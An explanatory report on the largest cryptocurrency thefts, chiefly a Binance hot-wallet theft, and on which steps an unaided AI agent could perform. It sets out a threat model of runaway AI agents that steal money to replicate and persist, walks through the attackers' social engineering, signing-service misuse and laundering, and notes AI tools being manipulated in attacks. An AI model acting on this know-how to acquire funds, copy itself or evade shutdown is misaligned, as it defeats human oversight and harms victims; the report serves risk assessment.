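# The skills behind record cryptocurrency thefts, and which of them AI agents have

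## The record thefts and how the money was guarded

Cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and no bank runs. Thieves have stolen it since its early years, mostly from exchanges, which are companies where people buy, sell and store it, and the sums have grown. On 29 October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) describes it as probably the biggest crypto theft in history. Two days after the theft, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for the North Korean activity behind the theft of some $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Accounts written before October 2026 call the Bybit theft the record.

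People carried out these thefts. Could an AI agent with no human controller commit one of this size? An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a messaging account. Having no human controller means that nobody chooses the agent's target, approves its steps, repairs its errors or lends it an identity, though it may deceive people along the way. Hackers who use AI assistants don't meet this condition. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026) quotes an investigator who thinks that TraderTraitor already makes ample use of AI, which is a separate worry.

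### Why a runaway AI would want cryptocurrency

The question goes back at least to 2023, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out what an AI would need to do to survive on its own. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install and improve copies of itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. Its two examples of making money were freelance work and cybercrime. The definition did not require that the AI be able to escape from its developer, because somebody else might steal or leak the model and set it running.

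Cryptocurrency fits the money-making part of that definition because it needs no bank account. Anybody can create an address and receive funds there without registering or showing identification, and nobody can reverse a payment once the network has settled it. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) discuss "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may hold their own wallets. Somebody might build such an agent to persist, or an ordinary service agent might escape its closed environment and copy itself. They explain why it would seek money by instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as resources and self-preservation, because these help with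 almost any goal. This argument describes a tendency and leaves open whether any particular system would act on it. They also think it is unclear whom the law could act against if no human directs the agent's transactions.

The survey by Allen and colleagues also gives a reason for doubt. In the tests it cites, models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread, but they could not complete the whole process of copying themselves onto outside machines, and they had particular trouble with identity checks. Those tests date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Even an agent that fails a bank's identity check can receive stolen coins, but it may have trouble spending them, since a seller of computing power may also check who is paying.

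Other researchers have raised the same concern. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), a position paper by Bill Marino and Ari Juels, argues that cryptocurrency's special properties could give AI new ways to do harm. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats agents that acquire, manage and spend resources as a qualitatively new class of AI system. These sources are not entirely independent of the IC3 survey, because Juels also co-edited it, though the survey had more than two dozen contributors from universities and industry, according to the University of Bern (2026).

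TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for investigators and businesses, put the typical hack of early 2026 at about $219,000 in *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026). That sum already rents a good deal of computing, so a runaway AI could survive on far less than the billions involved in record thefts. The record thefts are the right benchmark for how much damage an unaided agent could do.

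### One withdrawal, from request to payment

Suppose a customer asks an exchange to pay out 1,000 USDT, a token that the company Tether issues and pegs to one dollar. Until the payout, the customer's balance is only a row in the exchange's database. The tokens sit on a blockchain with other customers' tokens, at an address the exchange controls.

Whoever can use an address's private key, a secret number *d*, controls the address. On the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains, *d* lies between 1 and roughly 10⁷⁷. The matching public key is *Q* = *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on a mathematical curve, and the address is derived from *Q*. A computer can calculate *Q* from *d* almost instantly, but nobody has a practical way to calculate *d* from *Q*. With *d*, the exchange can sign a message *m*, such as "move 1,000 USDT from this address to that one", to produce a signature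 *s* = Sign(*d*, *m*). Any computer on the network can then run the check Verify(*Q*, *m*, *s*) without learning *d*. The check fails if anyone changes one digit of the amount.

Allen and colleagues write that owning a bitcoin simply means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the blockchain. A valid signature therefore proves that someone who could use the key signed that exact message, but not that they were entitled to use it or understood what the message would do. Most of the largest thefts exploited that gap.

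An exchange can't have a person sign each withdrawal by hand. Its software checks the customer's balance and limits, then passes the request to a signing service, an internal program that produces valid signatures automatically. A store of funds whose signing system is connected to the internet is called a hot wallet. This arrangement is fast, but anyone who can send the signing service an instruction it will accept can spend the money without seeing the key. Binance's account of its theft describes this kind of access. The company said publicly that the attacker had used an internal signing service "to initiate transactions outside the normal withdrawal process", as quoted in The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool*. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that Binance had found no evidence of leaked private keys. Both statements come from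 the victim, and its investigation was still open.

The signed message then goes to the USDT smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. The contract lists how many tokens each address has. When it receives a valid message, it subtracts 1,000 from the exchange's entry and adds 1,000 to the customer's. Tether can also freeze an entry, but bitcoin and ether, the native coins of their blockchains, have no issuer who could do that. If a smart contract has a flaw, an attacker may be able to make it pay out without using anyone's key or deceiving anyone.

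When the hot wallet runs low, the exchange refills it from a cold wallet, whose keys it keeps offline, often on small hardware devices. Cold wallets usually hold most of the money, and many are multisignature wallets, which pay out only when a set number of key holders, called signers, approve, such as three out of five. A thief therefore can't take the money with one stolen key. But the signers depend on a screen to show them what they are approving, and at Bybit the attackers had tampered with the software behind the screen.

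Some thefts hit services other than exchanges. Ronin, Poly Network and Kelp DAO lost money through bridges, which lock tokens on one blockchain and release counterparts on another. Bridges depend on verifiers to confirm that the tokens were locked. Drift is a trading platform that runs on smart contracts, and a small council of signers can change its rules.

### The largest thefts

The table lists nine of the largest thefts, in order of loss. The Binance figure comes from The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), and those for Bybit, Kelp DAO and Drift come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). The Ronin figure comes from the *Skynet DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) by CertiK, a company that audits smart contracts. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) gives the figure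 for DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange. The figures for Poly Network, Coincheck and WazirX are the commonly reported ones, rounded.

| Victim | Date | Loss | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Attackers infected engineers' computers, partly through a fake job interview, and misused the service that signs for the hot wallets |
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.46 billion | Signers of a cold wallet approved a fraudulent transaction on a tampered interface |
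| Ronin | March 2022 | $625 million | Attackers deceived an employee and obtained five of the bridge's nine verifier keys |
| Poly Network | August 2021 | about $610 million | An attacker exploited a flaw in the bridge's smart contracts |
| Coincheck | January 2018 | about $530 million | Attackers infected staff computers and took the key of a hot wallet |
| DMM Bitcoin | May 2024 | $308 million | Attackers deceived an employee of the firm that supplied its wallet software, then altered a genuine payment request |
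| Kelp DAO | 18 April 2026 | $292 million | Attackers broke into machines that supplied data to the bridge's only verifier |
| Drift | 1 April 2026 | $285 million | After months of contact, signers approved transactions in advance without knowing their purpose |
| WazirX | July 2024 | about $230 million | Signers of a multisignature wallet approved a transaction other than the one on their screens |

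The losses are valued at the time of the theft, so sources differ slightly depending on the price they use. They also don't show how much the thieves kept. Poly Network's attacker returned nearly everything. The Block reports that Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by early November, and according to Ekonomist's *FBI'dan Binance operasyonu*, the FBI seized more than $1.2 billion, some of which may be the same money. Subtracting only Binance's figure leaves about $3.5 billion, more than twice the whole Bybit loss.

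The Poly Network theft was the only one in which a flaw in a smart contract was enough by itself. Kelp DAO is harder to classify. Its bridge relied on a single verifier, which TRM Labs calls a design flaw, but the attackers exploited that weakness by breaking into computers and feeding the verifier false data.

### How much was lost to flaws in code

TRM has attributed 100 thefts to North Korea since 2022, according to Forbes BiH's *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026). Thirteen of them exploited a vulnerability in code, and those 13 brought in about 1% of the value stolen. CertiK, working from its own list of incidents, also found that North Korean attackers rarely rely on flaws in smart contracts and get in mostly by deceiving people.

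TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) gives a total of $12.8 billion since 2017, about half of it from Binance. Without the Binance theft, code exploits would still make up only about 2% of the total, up from 1%.

A more serious limit is that the count covers only North Korean hackers, who may be better at deceiving people than at finding bugs. Other thieves have stolen large sums by exploiting code alone. The bridge Wormhole, which is not in the table, lost more than $300 million that way in February 2022. Across all attackers, TRM Labs counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, with losses of $972 million. Compromises of infrastructure and operations (keys, signing systems, staff, machines) made up about 15% of the incidents but 76% of the losses. These roughly 31 incidents averaged $24 million each, while the other 176 or so averaged a little over $1 million.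 So the pattern holds beyond North Korea, though less strongly.

Forbes BiH reports that TRM counted $8.7 billion stolen in 325 incidents over the year, with North Korea responsible for about 85%. That share is about $7.4 billion, the figure in TRM's headline. Without Binance, the year's total would be about $2.4 billion.

An agent whose only skill was finding flaws in smart contracts, even if it were superb at it, would therefore have helped with many of the year's thefts but few of the large ones. This assumes that the flaws human thieves have found are representative of those that exist. An agent that can search cheaply and around the clock might find flaws that allow larger thefts.

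### A dozen people

Experts cited in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times believe that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, within a North Korean hacking force of thousands. If there are twelve, and all of them worked only on Binance from the first intrusion in June until the end of October, the theft took about five person-years of skilled work. The cost of running twelve copies of an agent for that long would be negligible for an AI developer.

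There are several reasons not to rely on the number. It is an outside estimate of a secret unit, and TraderTraitor is the FBI's label for a set of activities, so nobody outside can say that the same individuals robbed Bybit and Binance. The security researcher samczsun, in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, lists TraderTraitor as one of several groups that emerged from the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency, and such groups may share people and tools. Failed attempts also take labour, and The Block reports that Binance stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. The core team also has help that an agent alone would lack. TRM Labs found that Chinese intermediaries, rather than the North Koreans, were handling almost all of the current phase of laundering the Kelp DAO money. The state also trains the hackers from youth and shelters them from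 arrest.

The small number suggests that manpower was not the scarce resource. The team needed a few skills, all at a high level and in the same operation.

### The steps of a theft

A theft like the one at Binance has five steps: choosing and winning over people, getting into machines, obtaining signatures, moving and keeping the money, and staying unnoticed. The division is a little artificial, since staying unnoticed runs alongside the other four steps and some thefts skip a step. Poly Network's attacker, for example, had nobody to win over. The division is still useful because an agent could be excellent at one step and hopeless at the next. Any step that agents cannot yet do unaided is a human bottleneck, where the operation has to wait for a person however good the agents are at the rest.

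The money itself can be that bottleneck, because issuers can freeze some tokens. Tether and Circle, which issue dollar tokens, froze about $2.4 billion within 37 minutes of the start of the Binance attack, according to TRM's head of policy, quoted in Forbes BiH. That was more than a third of the haul, and a thief would have lost it however well they had carried out the rest of the theft.

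## The Binance theft of October 2026, step by step

Nearly everything the public knows about how the thieves got inside Binance comes from Binance itself. The company posted a preliminary report on X on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft, describing a campaign that began in June and ended with attackers controlling three engineers' computers. Outsiders can check the events of the last evening on the blockchains, which show when the money moved and which wallets signed for it, but they can't check the earlier months this way. Binance wrote that its findings "will be subject to further independent review", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026).

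Binance had already changed its explanation once. On 30 October it pointed to one engineer's laptop. IBTimes UK's *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack May Have Started With One Engineer's Laptop* (2026) described the laptop as only a possible starting point. Within days Binance had found further points of entry.

### June: a tampered download

In June an engineer on Binance's Wallet DevOps team, which maintains the systems that the exchange's wallets run on, searched the web for a popular AI coding tool and ended up installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software on Macs. He had clicked on a malicious search advert, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. The advert made the fake appear above the real version in the search results, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in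 The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

Binance's security team noticed something odd, replaced the engineer's computer and reset his credentials, which made any passwords the attackers had taken useless. But the attackers still knew what his job was and who his colleagues on the wallet team were.

It isn't clear that the attackers were after this man in particular. An advert reaches anyone who searches, so they may have been targeting developers in general and learned only afterwards that one of them worked at Binance. But Binance presents the download as the first step of a single campaign. Its co-founder Changpeng Zhao went further, describing a "prolonged multi month/year attack targeting hundreds of employees and systems", of which only a few were compromised. If Zhao is right, the sequence of three engineers leaves out many failed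 attempts that nobody has described.

### September: a job that didn't exist

The next victim was a software engineer looking for a new job. His profile on a legitimate recruitment platform mentioned Binance, and in September someone posing as a project director wrote to him there. In a first interview, a fake human-resources representative shared a personal social media account with photos and videos to win his trust. In a second, he spoke to the fake chief executive of the fictitious company. Near the end of that interview, the chief executive told him to download a coding assignment onto his work computer, and malware hidden in the assignment ran as he set it up.

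Accounts differ over which of these conversations took place on live video, which matters because a live face is harder to fake than an email. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports a video call with the chief executive, and The Straits Times reports that the engineer met him "virtually". Moon, in *Binance Attackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, reports that the first interview, with the human-resources representative, was on live video and the second was in a chat app. Binance's report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, also places the second interview "in a popular social chat app". The first interview was therefore probably on live video, and the second may have been too, since most chat apps carry video calls. Either way, the attackers had to keep up at least one live conversation on camera and keep three invented people consistent with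 one another.

Binance called the malware "zero-day", a term that normally describes a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst quoted by Help Net Security, objected that there is no such thing as zero-day malware. In his view, two employees had run malicious programs that Binance's protection failed to recognise. Nothing in the published descriptions contradicts him. The malware disguised its code and replaced a genuine component of a developer tool with a malicious copy, and neither technique requires a newly discovered flaw. The attackers therefore needed malware that Binance's defences would miss, which is less demanding than "zero-day" suggests.

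### 20 October: the internal AI tool

On 20 October the attackers used the job-seeking engineer's computer and an AI tool that Binance runs for its staff to take control of two more computers. One belonged to the DevOps engineer whose machine Binance had replaced in June, and the other to a wallet software engineer. The Straits Times' source said that only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets, so the attackers probably used what they had learned in June about who worked on them to decide whose machines to look for.

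Press accounts of the report don't describe the AI tool or how it gave access to other people's machines. The tool may have had permission to act on employees' computers, so anyone logged in as an employee could have misused it. Or the attackers may have given the model misleading instructions that made it do something its owners never intended. Binance says it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which determine who can use it and what it can reach. This is slight evidence that the tool had excessive permissions, though Binance would probably have rebuilt the controls whatever had gone wrong.

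Some headlines give the tool a larger part. Constantin opens by writing that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets, but according to the sequence of events later in the same article, it only got them from one engineer's computer to two others. They still had to find a way to the signing service. The AI also belonged to the victim, so the episode isn't evidence that an AI agent can run a theft. Whether the thieves had AI of their own is a separate dispute. The episode does bear on how hard this step was, since the attackers deceived one person in September and apparently didn't have to deceive anyone else to reach the next two machines.

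The attackers found a token on the DevOps engineer's computer. The token, a kind of digital pass, let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a server, isolated from its other programs. With the token, the attackers could start their own program inside Binance's systems.

The theft came nine days later. Nobody has published an account of what the attackers did in that time, though they presumably spent some of it learning how Binance's signing service worked. According to Financial Express' *Binance hack*, TRM Labs found that preparations began at least 36 hours before the first transfer. They had therefore begun by the morning of 28 October.

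### 29 October: twenty minutes

Between 17:15 and 19:56 UTC on 29 October, the attackers logged on to the wallet software engineer's computer, used credentials they had stolen from the DevOps engineer to start a container, and ran a script in it. Nine minutes later, they began taking money.

From 20:05 to 20:09, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, the coin of the XRP Ledger blockchain, to an address the attackers controlled. Hot wallets on the Solana and Optimism blockchains then sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP. Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* reports that the large transfers triggered an internal alert, and that Binance began investigating at once. Meanwhile, another hot wallet sent 18,270 bitcoin to the attackers.

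At 20:20 the attackers turned to Ethereum. Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026), which promotes a security product but reproduces TRM's timeline in detail, describes one transaction that carried 50 permissions, each signed by a Binance hot wallet. Each permission let a smart contract that only the attackers controlled spend from that wallet. Three minutes and 24 seconds later, the attackers had emptied the wallet, taking 167,464 ether and 63 kinds of token, including 1.615 billion USDT. They also used the wallet to reach a separate Binance account and take 823 million USDC, Circle's dollar token.

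The four minutes of XRP transfers accounted for less than 8% of the loss, though they have had much of the attention. TRM put the total at $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, including about $3.79 billion on Ethereum, $1.47 billion on Bitcoin and $628 million on Tron. That leaves about $470 million for the XRP Ledger and six other blockchains combined.

The Ethereum permissions came 15 minutes after the first XRP transfer. Shutting down the signing service in that time might have saved most of the Ethereum money, but 15 minutes is very little time for people to notice a problem, understand it and agree to switch off a central system at the world's largest exchange. The attackers had planned ahead, and TRM found that most of the money moved within about 20 minutes.

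Binance's total of $6.34 billion differs from TRM's by $20 million, or about 0.3%. Slightly different prices for dozens of tokens can easily produce a gap of this size, and Binance has said its final figure may still change for that reason.

### Why nobody had to steal a private key

A signing service signs any message it accepts as a proper instruction, so a thief who can choose the messages doesn't need the key. The network accepts the signed message because the signature is genuine, and the signature doesn't show that the instruction came from a script in an unauthorized container.

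Binance says it found no evidence of a leaked key. That statement alone would be weak evidence, since a leak would be even more embarrassing than what Binance has admitted, but TRM's analysis of the blockchains supports it. Live Trading News reports that Binance wallets on nine networks, with different key types and signing schemes, all produced valid signatures for the attacker within about half an hour. TRM thinks the most likely explanation is that the attacker could make the signing system sign whatever they chose. A thief who had copied the keys would have needed many of them, of several types. That is possible if Binance stored them together, but access to one service is a simpler explanation.

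This method can steal only what is in hot wallets, because the service signs only for those. The Block's *Binance* (2026), a retrospective on the theft and the market's reaction, puts the loss at about 4.4% of Binance's holdings, the smallest share in any exchange hack for which The Block could estimate one. The exchange had $134.6 billion in reserves afterwards. The theft set a record because Binance is so large, and an attacker with the same skills and access at a smaller exchange would have stolen far less. The Bybit thieves targeted a cold wallet and needed people to approve the payment.

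### Why halting withdrawals didn't stop the losses

Binance suspended withdrawals after it detected the attack, but for two reasons unauthorised transfers continued until 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first.

The simpler one is that the attackers were giving instructions directly to the signing service, and suspending withdrawals only stops customers' requests from reaching it.

The other reason is how permissions work on Ethereum. An ordinary payment there needs its own signature, so a thief who loses access to the signing service can make no more payments. In 2025 Ethereum adopted EIP-7702, which allows an account to give some of its rights to a smart contract. The account signs once, and from then on the contract can move the account's funds whenever its controller tells it to. The permission is stored on the blockchain, so shutting off the company's own systems doesn't revoke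 it.

To cancel the permission, Binance had to record a new one on the blockchain that pointed the wallet to an empty address. According to Finance.ua, its team had to work out a special procedure for this during the emergency. They finished at 00:10 UTC on 30 October, three hours and 50 minutes after the attackers had set up their permission. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, had been waiting in the network's queue and went through at 23:56. (Help Net Security places it after the cancellation, which doesn't fit these times.) At the price implied by TRM's figures, it was worth roughly $6.5 million, or about a thousandth of the total. As far as anyone can tell, the long delay therefore added little to the loss, and the failure that cost the most happened in the first 20 minutes.

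### What the thieves kept

Much of the stolen money was in tokens that their issuers can freeze. Tether froze about $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million. Binance co-founder Yi He said that Ripple, a company closely tied to the XRP Ledger, had frozen around $200 million. TRM puts the total at about $2.7 billion, including two smaller freezes. Binance first gave a figure of about $3 billion, then reported about $2.85 billion "frozen or intercepted", which may cover more than the issuers' freezes.

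The issuers acted quickly, but the sources differ on the timing. TRM's head of policy counted 37 minutes from the start of the attack. TRM's timeline, as Live Trading News gives it, has Tether and Circle acting within about 40 minutes of the main Ethereum transfer, which began almost 20 minutes after the attack started. The thieves took most of the dollar tokens at about 20:23, so they held them for about 19 minutes on the first account and up to about 40 on the second. They failed to exchange most of them in that time for something that nobody could freeze, which cost them more than any other weakness in the operation. They may have been unable to find buyers for so much so quickly, or they may have planned badly.

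TRM also found more than 420,000 ether and all 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer can freeze. The thieves took only 167,464 ether from the main hot wallet, so they probably bought much of the rest with other stolen tokens. This agrees with the FBI's statement that they were converting the assets "primarily into Ethereum", quoted in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

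Greig also reports figures on the laundering from Elliptic, another tracing company. By 2 November the thieves had used about 12,000 wallets for some 40,000 transactions, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, 12,000 wallets take about three and a half days, so the activity had gone on almost without a break since the theft. No team of people makes transactions by hand at that pace, and Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson called the process "on autopilot".

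Accounts conflict on who ran it. Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis, a third tracing company, attributes the automation to TraderTraitor and says the group had its procedures in place beforehand. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, says TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers. Each could be right about a different stage. If Barnhart is right about this theft, the thieves' share of the remaining $3.5 billion is smaller than it looks, and part of the work depended on criminal contacts built up over years.

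Freezing stolen money also doesn't return it to its owners. Legal experts have asked who will be entitled to claim the frozen money when the owners and the tokens' issuers are in different countries, according to Financial Express. The same question applies to the $1.2 billion or more that the FBI reportedly seized later. Binance covered the loss from company funds and began reopening withdrawals on 1 November.

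### How firm the findings are

The US Secret Service joined the FBI in blaming TraderTraitor. TRM reached the same conclusion with "high confidence", and Chainalysis was equally confident that North Korea was behind the theft. North Korea denies it, and The Block reports that Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation". The investigators' agreement is strong evidence, but weaker than three or four independent confirmations would be, because they work partly from the same blockchain data and often share information. The thief's identity matters little for judging what skills the theft required.

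The account of what happened inside Binance is less certain. Richard Teng, the co-chief executive, said that the attacker had used "a self-destruct mechanism that destroyed tooling and traces as they went". Some of the evidence is gone, so investigators may have missed whole routes of entry. Binance also has reasons to stress how sophisticated its attackers were. It is unlikely to have invented the dates, the fake interview and the three engineers, because those details are specific and embarrassing. The length of each stage is more doubtful, because the times are counted from the first sign that Binance found.

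### The operation divided into steps

The table below divides the operation into the five steps of a theft. The skills listed are inferences from what the attackers did, since nobody has published an account from their side. The times overlap, and several are upper or lower limits.

| Step | What the attackers did | Skill it required | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and winning over people | Learned who worked on the wallets; posed as a project director, a human-resources representative and a chief executive to recruit an engineer | Inventing people who survive a background look; holding a natural conversation on live video; knowing how developers are hired | At most seven weeks, from a first message in September to the use of his computer on 20 October |
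| Getting into machines | Infected one computer through a download in June and another through the coding assignment; used the internal AI tool to reach two more | Writing malware that Binance's protection would miss; finding a way through an unfamiliar company's systems | One day for the last two computers, after four months of approaches |
| Obtaining signatures | Used a stolen token to run a program inside Binance and gave the signing service instructions; set up lasting permissions on Ethereum | Understanding a private signing system well enough to use it correctly at the first real attempt; programming for ten blockchains | Nine days from reaching the engineers' computers; under three hours to launch; about 20 minutes to take most of the money |
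| Moving and keeping the money | Converted tokens into ether and spread the funds over thousands of wallets; lost about $2.85 billion to freezes and interceptions | Automating large transfers; trading billions without being stopped; possibly, having launderers willing to buy | Between about 19 and 40 minutes from taking most of the dollar tokens to the big freezes; days of continuous transfers afterwards |
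| Staying unnoticed | Disguised the malware and erased traces; came back by another route after Binance caught the June infection | Restraint, and the ability to change plan after a failure without giving away the next attempt | Nearly five months in all, including at least nine days on the computers of the wallet engineers |

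## How to judge whether an AI agent could do a step unaided

The people who robbed Binance needed skills as different as interviewing a job applicant on video and writing programs for ten blockchains, and no single test covers that range. The practical way to judge an AI agent is to ask, for each of the five steps, whether an agent has done it unaided, against what kind of target, and what the evidence is.

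### What counts as unaided

An agent acts unaided if no human controls it or knowingly helps it. People it deceives don't count as helpers, so an agent that had fooled the engineer into running the malicious coding assignment would still have acted unaided. Someone who knowingly appears in a video interview for the agent is helping it, and so is a launderer who knowingly buys its stolen coins, even if the agent found and paid these people itself.

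Somebody has to start the agent and give it a goal, so that doesn't count as help. But the goal must be general enough to leave the choice of target to the agent, such as "Make as much money as you can" rather than "rob Binance through its wallet team."

In a test of a single step, testers usually pick the target and give the agent whatever the previous step would have produced, such as a login to an engineer's computer. This help is fair when judging that step alone. But passes on five such tests, one per step, don't show that an agent can carry its own results from each step to the next, and different agents may have passed different tests.

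| Grade | When a step gets it |
|---|---|
| Done in the world | An agent has done the step unaided against a real organisation or person who had not agreed to a test |
| Done in tests | An agent has done it unaided in a simulation, or against people who had agreed to take part |
| Not shown | Nobody has published evidence of an agent doing it unaided, and there is no strong reason to think that agents can't |
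| Needs a person | The step calls for something that agents lack, such as a body or a verified legal identity, or agents have repeatedly failed at it without help |

"Not shown" means there is no evidence that agents can do the step unaided, but they may still have the skill. A step can keep this label for years because nobody is willing to run the test. For example, a realistic test of whether an agent can defraud people would involve defrauding real people. Only the label "needs a person" means a step is known to require a human.

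The grades also depend on how hard the target is. Breaking into a neglected server at a small firm and getting past the protection on a Binance engineer's laptop both count as "getting into machines", but an agent could manage the first years before the second. A grade shows that an agent has done something, but not how often it failed first.

### Which evidence counts for most

Real incidents rank highest as evidence because the staff, defences and money are real, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or the AI made the decisions. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* cites an announcement by the AI developer Anthropic that attackers had manipulated its Claude model to try to get into roughly 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. People were behind that attack, so it wasn't unaided as a whole. Outsiders can't tell whether the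 model did any single step without human direction, because they don't have Anthropic's logs.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which testers watch an agent attempt a multi-stage attack. The testers can record every command, so they know what the agent did by itself, but a real company might be harder to attack.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, rank third. They are repeatable, but their tasks are separate and mostly technical. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) reviewed two dozen cyber benchmarks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, written for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They discarded most, often because the tasks were multiple-choice or a language model marked the answers. They kept Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Neither measures social engineering, and the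 paper lists the lack of such a benchmark as a limitation. This is a large gap for cryptocurrency theft, because benchmarks are most informative about finding flaws in code, which has earned North Korean hackers very little, and least informative about deceiving employees, which has earned them far more.

Developers' own claims about their models are the weakest evidence, because developers benefit from both impressing customers and reassuring regulators, and outsiders usually can't check the claims. A claim deserves more weight when it embarrasses the developer or when the developer lets outsiders see the logs.

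The ranking has exceptions. A range test with a complete record is better evidence than a real theft in which the only sign of AI involvement is that an investigator found the work impressive.

### Rating an attack stage by stage

Two research groups have published methods for rating AI on each stage of an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks. They divided each attack into seven stages, from gathering information on the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and looked for the stages that required the most resources from attackers.

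To estimate those costs, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts to price 13 famous attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. The experts estimated how many days each stage would take a median-skilled Google expert working without AI, along with expenses such as hardware. The researchers converted days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck. Weaponization (building the malware and other tools) accounted for about 36% of the cost on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. Reconnaissance accounted for 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Delivery (getting the malware to the victim) accounted for 8%.

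The expert survey is a good guide to where AI would save attackers money, but a poor guide to where an agent working alone would get stuck. Building malware is expensive because it takes skilled people a long time, and an agent that could program well would make it cheap. Attending a meeting in person takes a human one afternoon, but an agent can't do it at all. Also, none of the 13 attacks was a cryptocurrency theft, and most involved no stolen money to move.

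Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early Google model that solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. That total is no guide to the agents of late 2026, but the differences between stages are still of interest. The model solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection, 30% of those about writing malware, 11% of those about gathering information, and 6% of those about exploiting flaws. Each percentage rests on few challenges (one success in 16 would give 6%). Even so, an overall score of 22% would have hidden the fact that the model was several times better at one stage than at another.

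The SaferAI method goes further and multiplies. Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. In each, the expected damage per year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage when it does. They split the chance of success into steps and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. With five steps,

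*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

where *p*₁ is the chance that the first step works, *p*₂ the chance that the second works once the first has, and so on.

The hard part is estimating *p*, the probability of success at each step. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts a benchmark task and asked how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step with the help of an AI that could solve it. Nine experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, a language model produced the estimates while playing five different experts. In the scenario that both covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that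 early estimates of this kind have to rely on expert judgement because many of the harms, including loss of control over an AI, have no precedent. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, so only the structure of the method is worth borrowing.

Both groups were studying people who use AI. When an AI tool is useless at one step, its user does that step by hand, and the attack is about as likely to succeed as it would be without AI. An unaided agent has no human to do the step for it, so its weakest step matters much more.

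### One weak step

Suppose an agent succeeds nine times in ten at each of four steps and once in ten at the fifth. These numbers are made up to illustrate the multiplication, and nobody has measured the real rates for any agent.

| Four stronger steps | Weakest step | Whole theft |
|---|---|---|
| 90% each | 10% | 6.6% |
| 100% each | 10% | 10% |
| 90% each | 50% | 33% |
| 90% each | 90% | 59% |

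Perfecting every step the agent is already good at raises its chance of completing all the steps from 6.6% to 10%. Raising its chance at the weak step alone to 50% brings the overall chance to 33%. An assessor should therefore change their estimate a lot if agents achieve even a mediocre result at the weak step, and very little if they improve at something they could already do.

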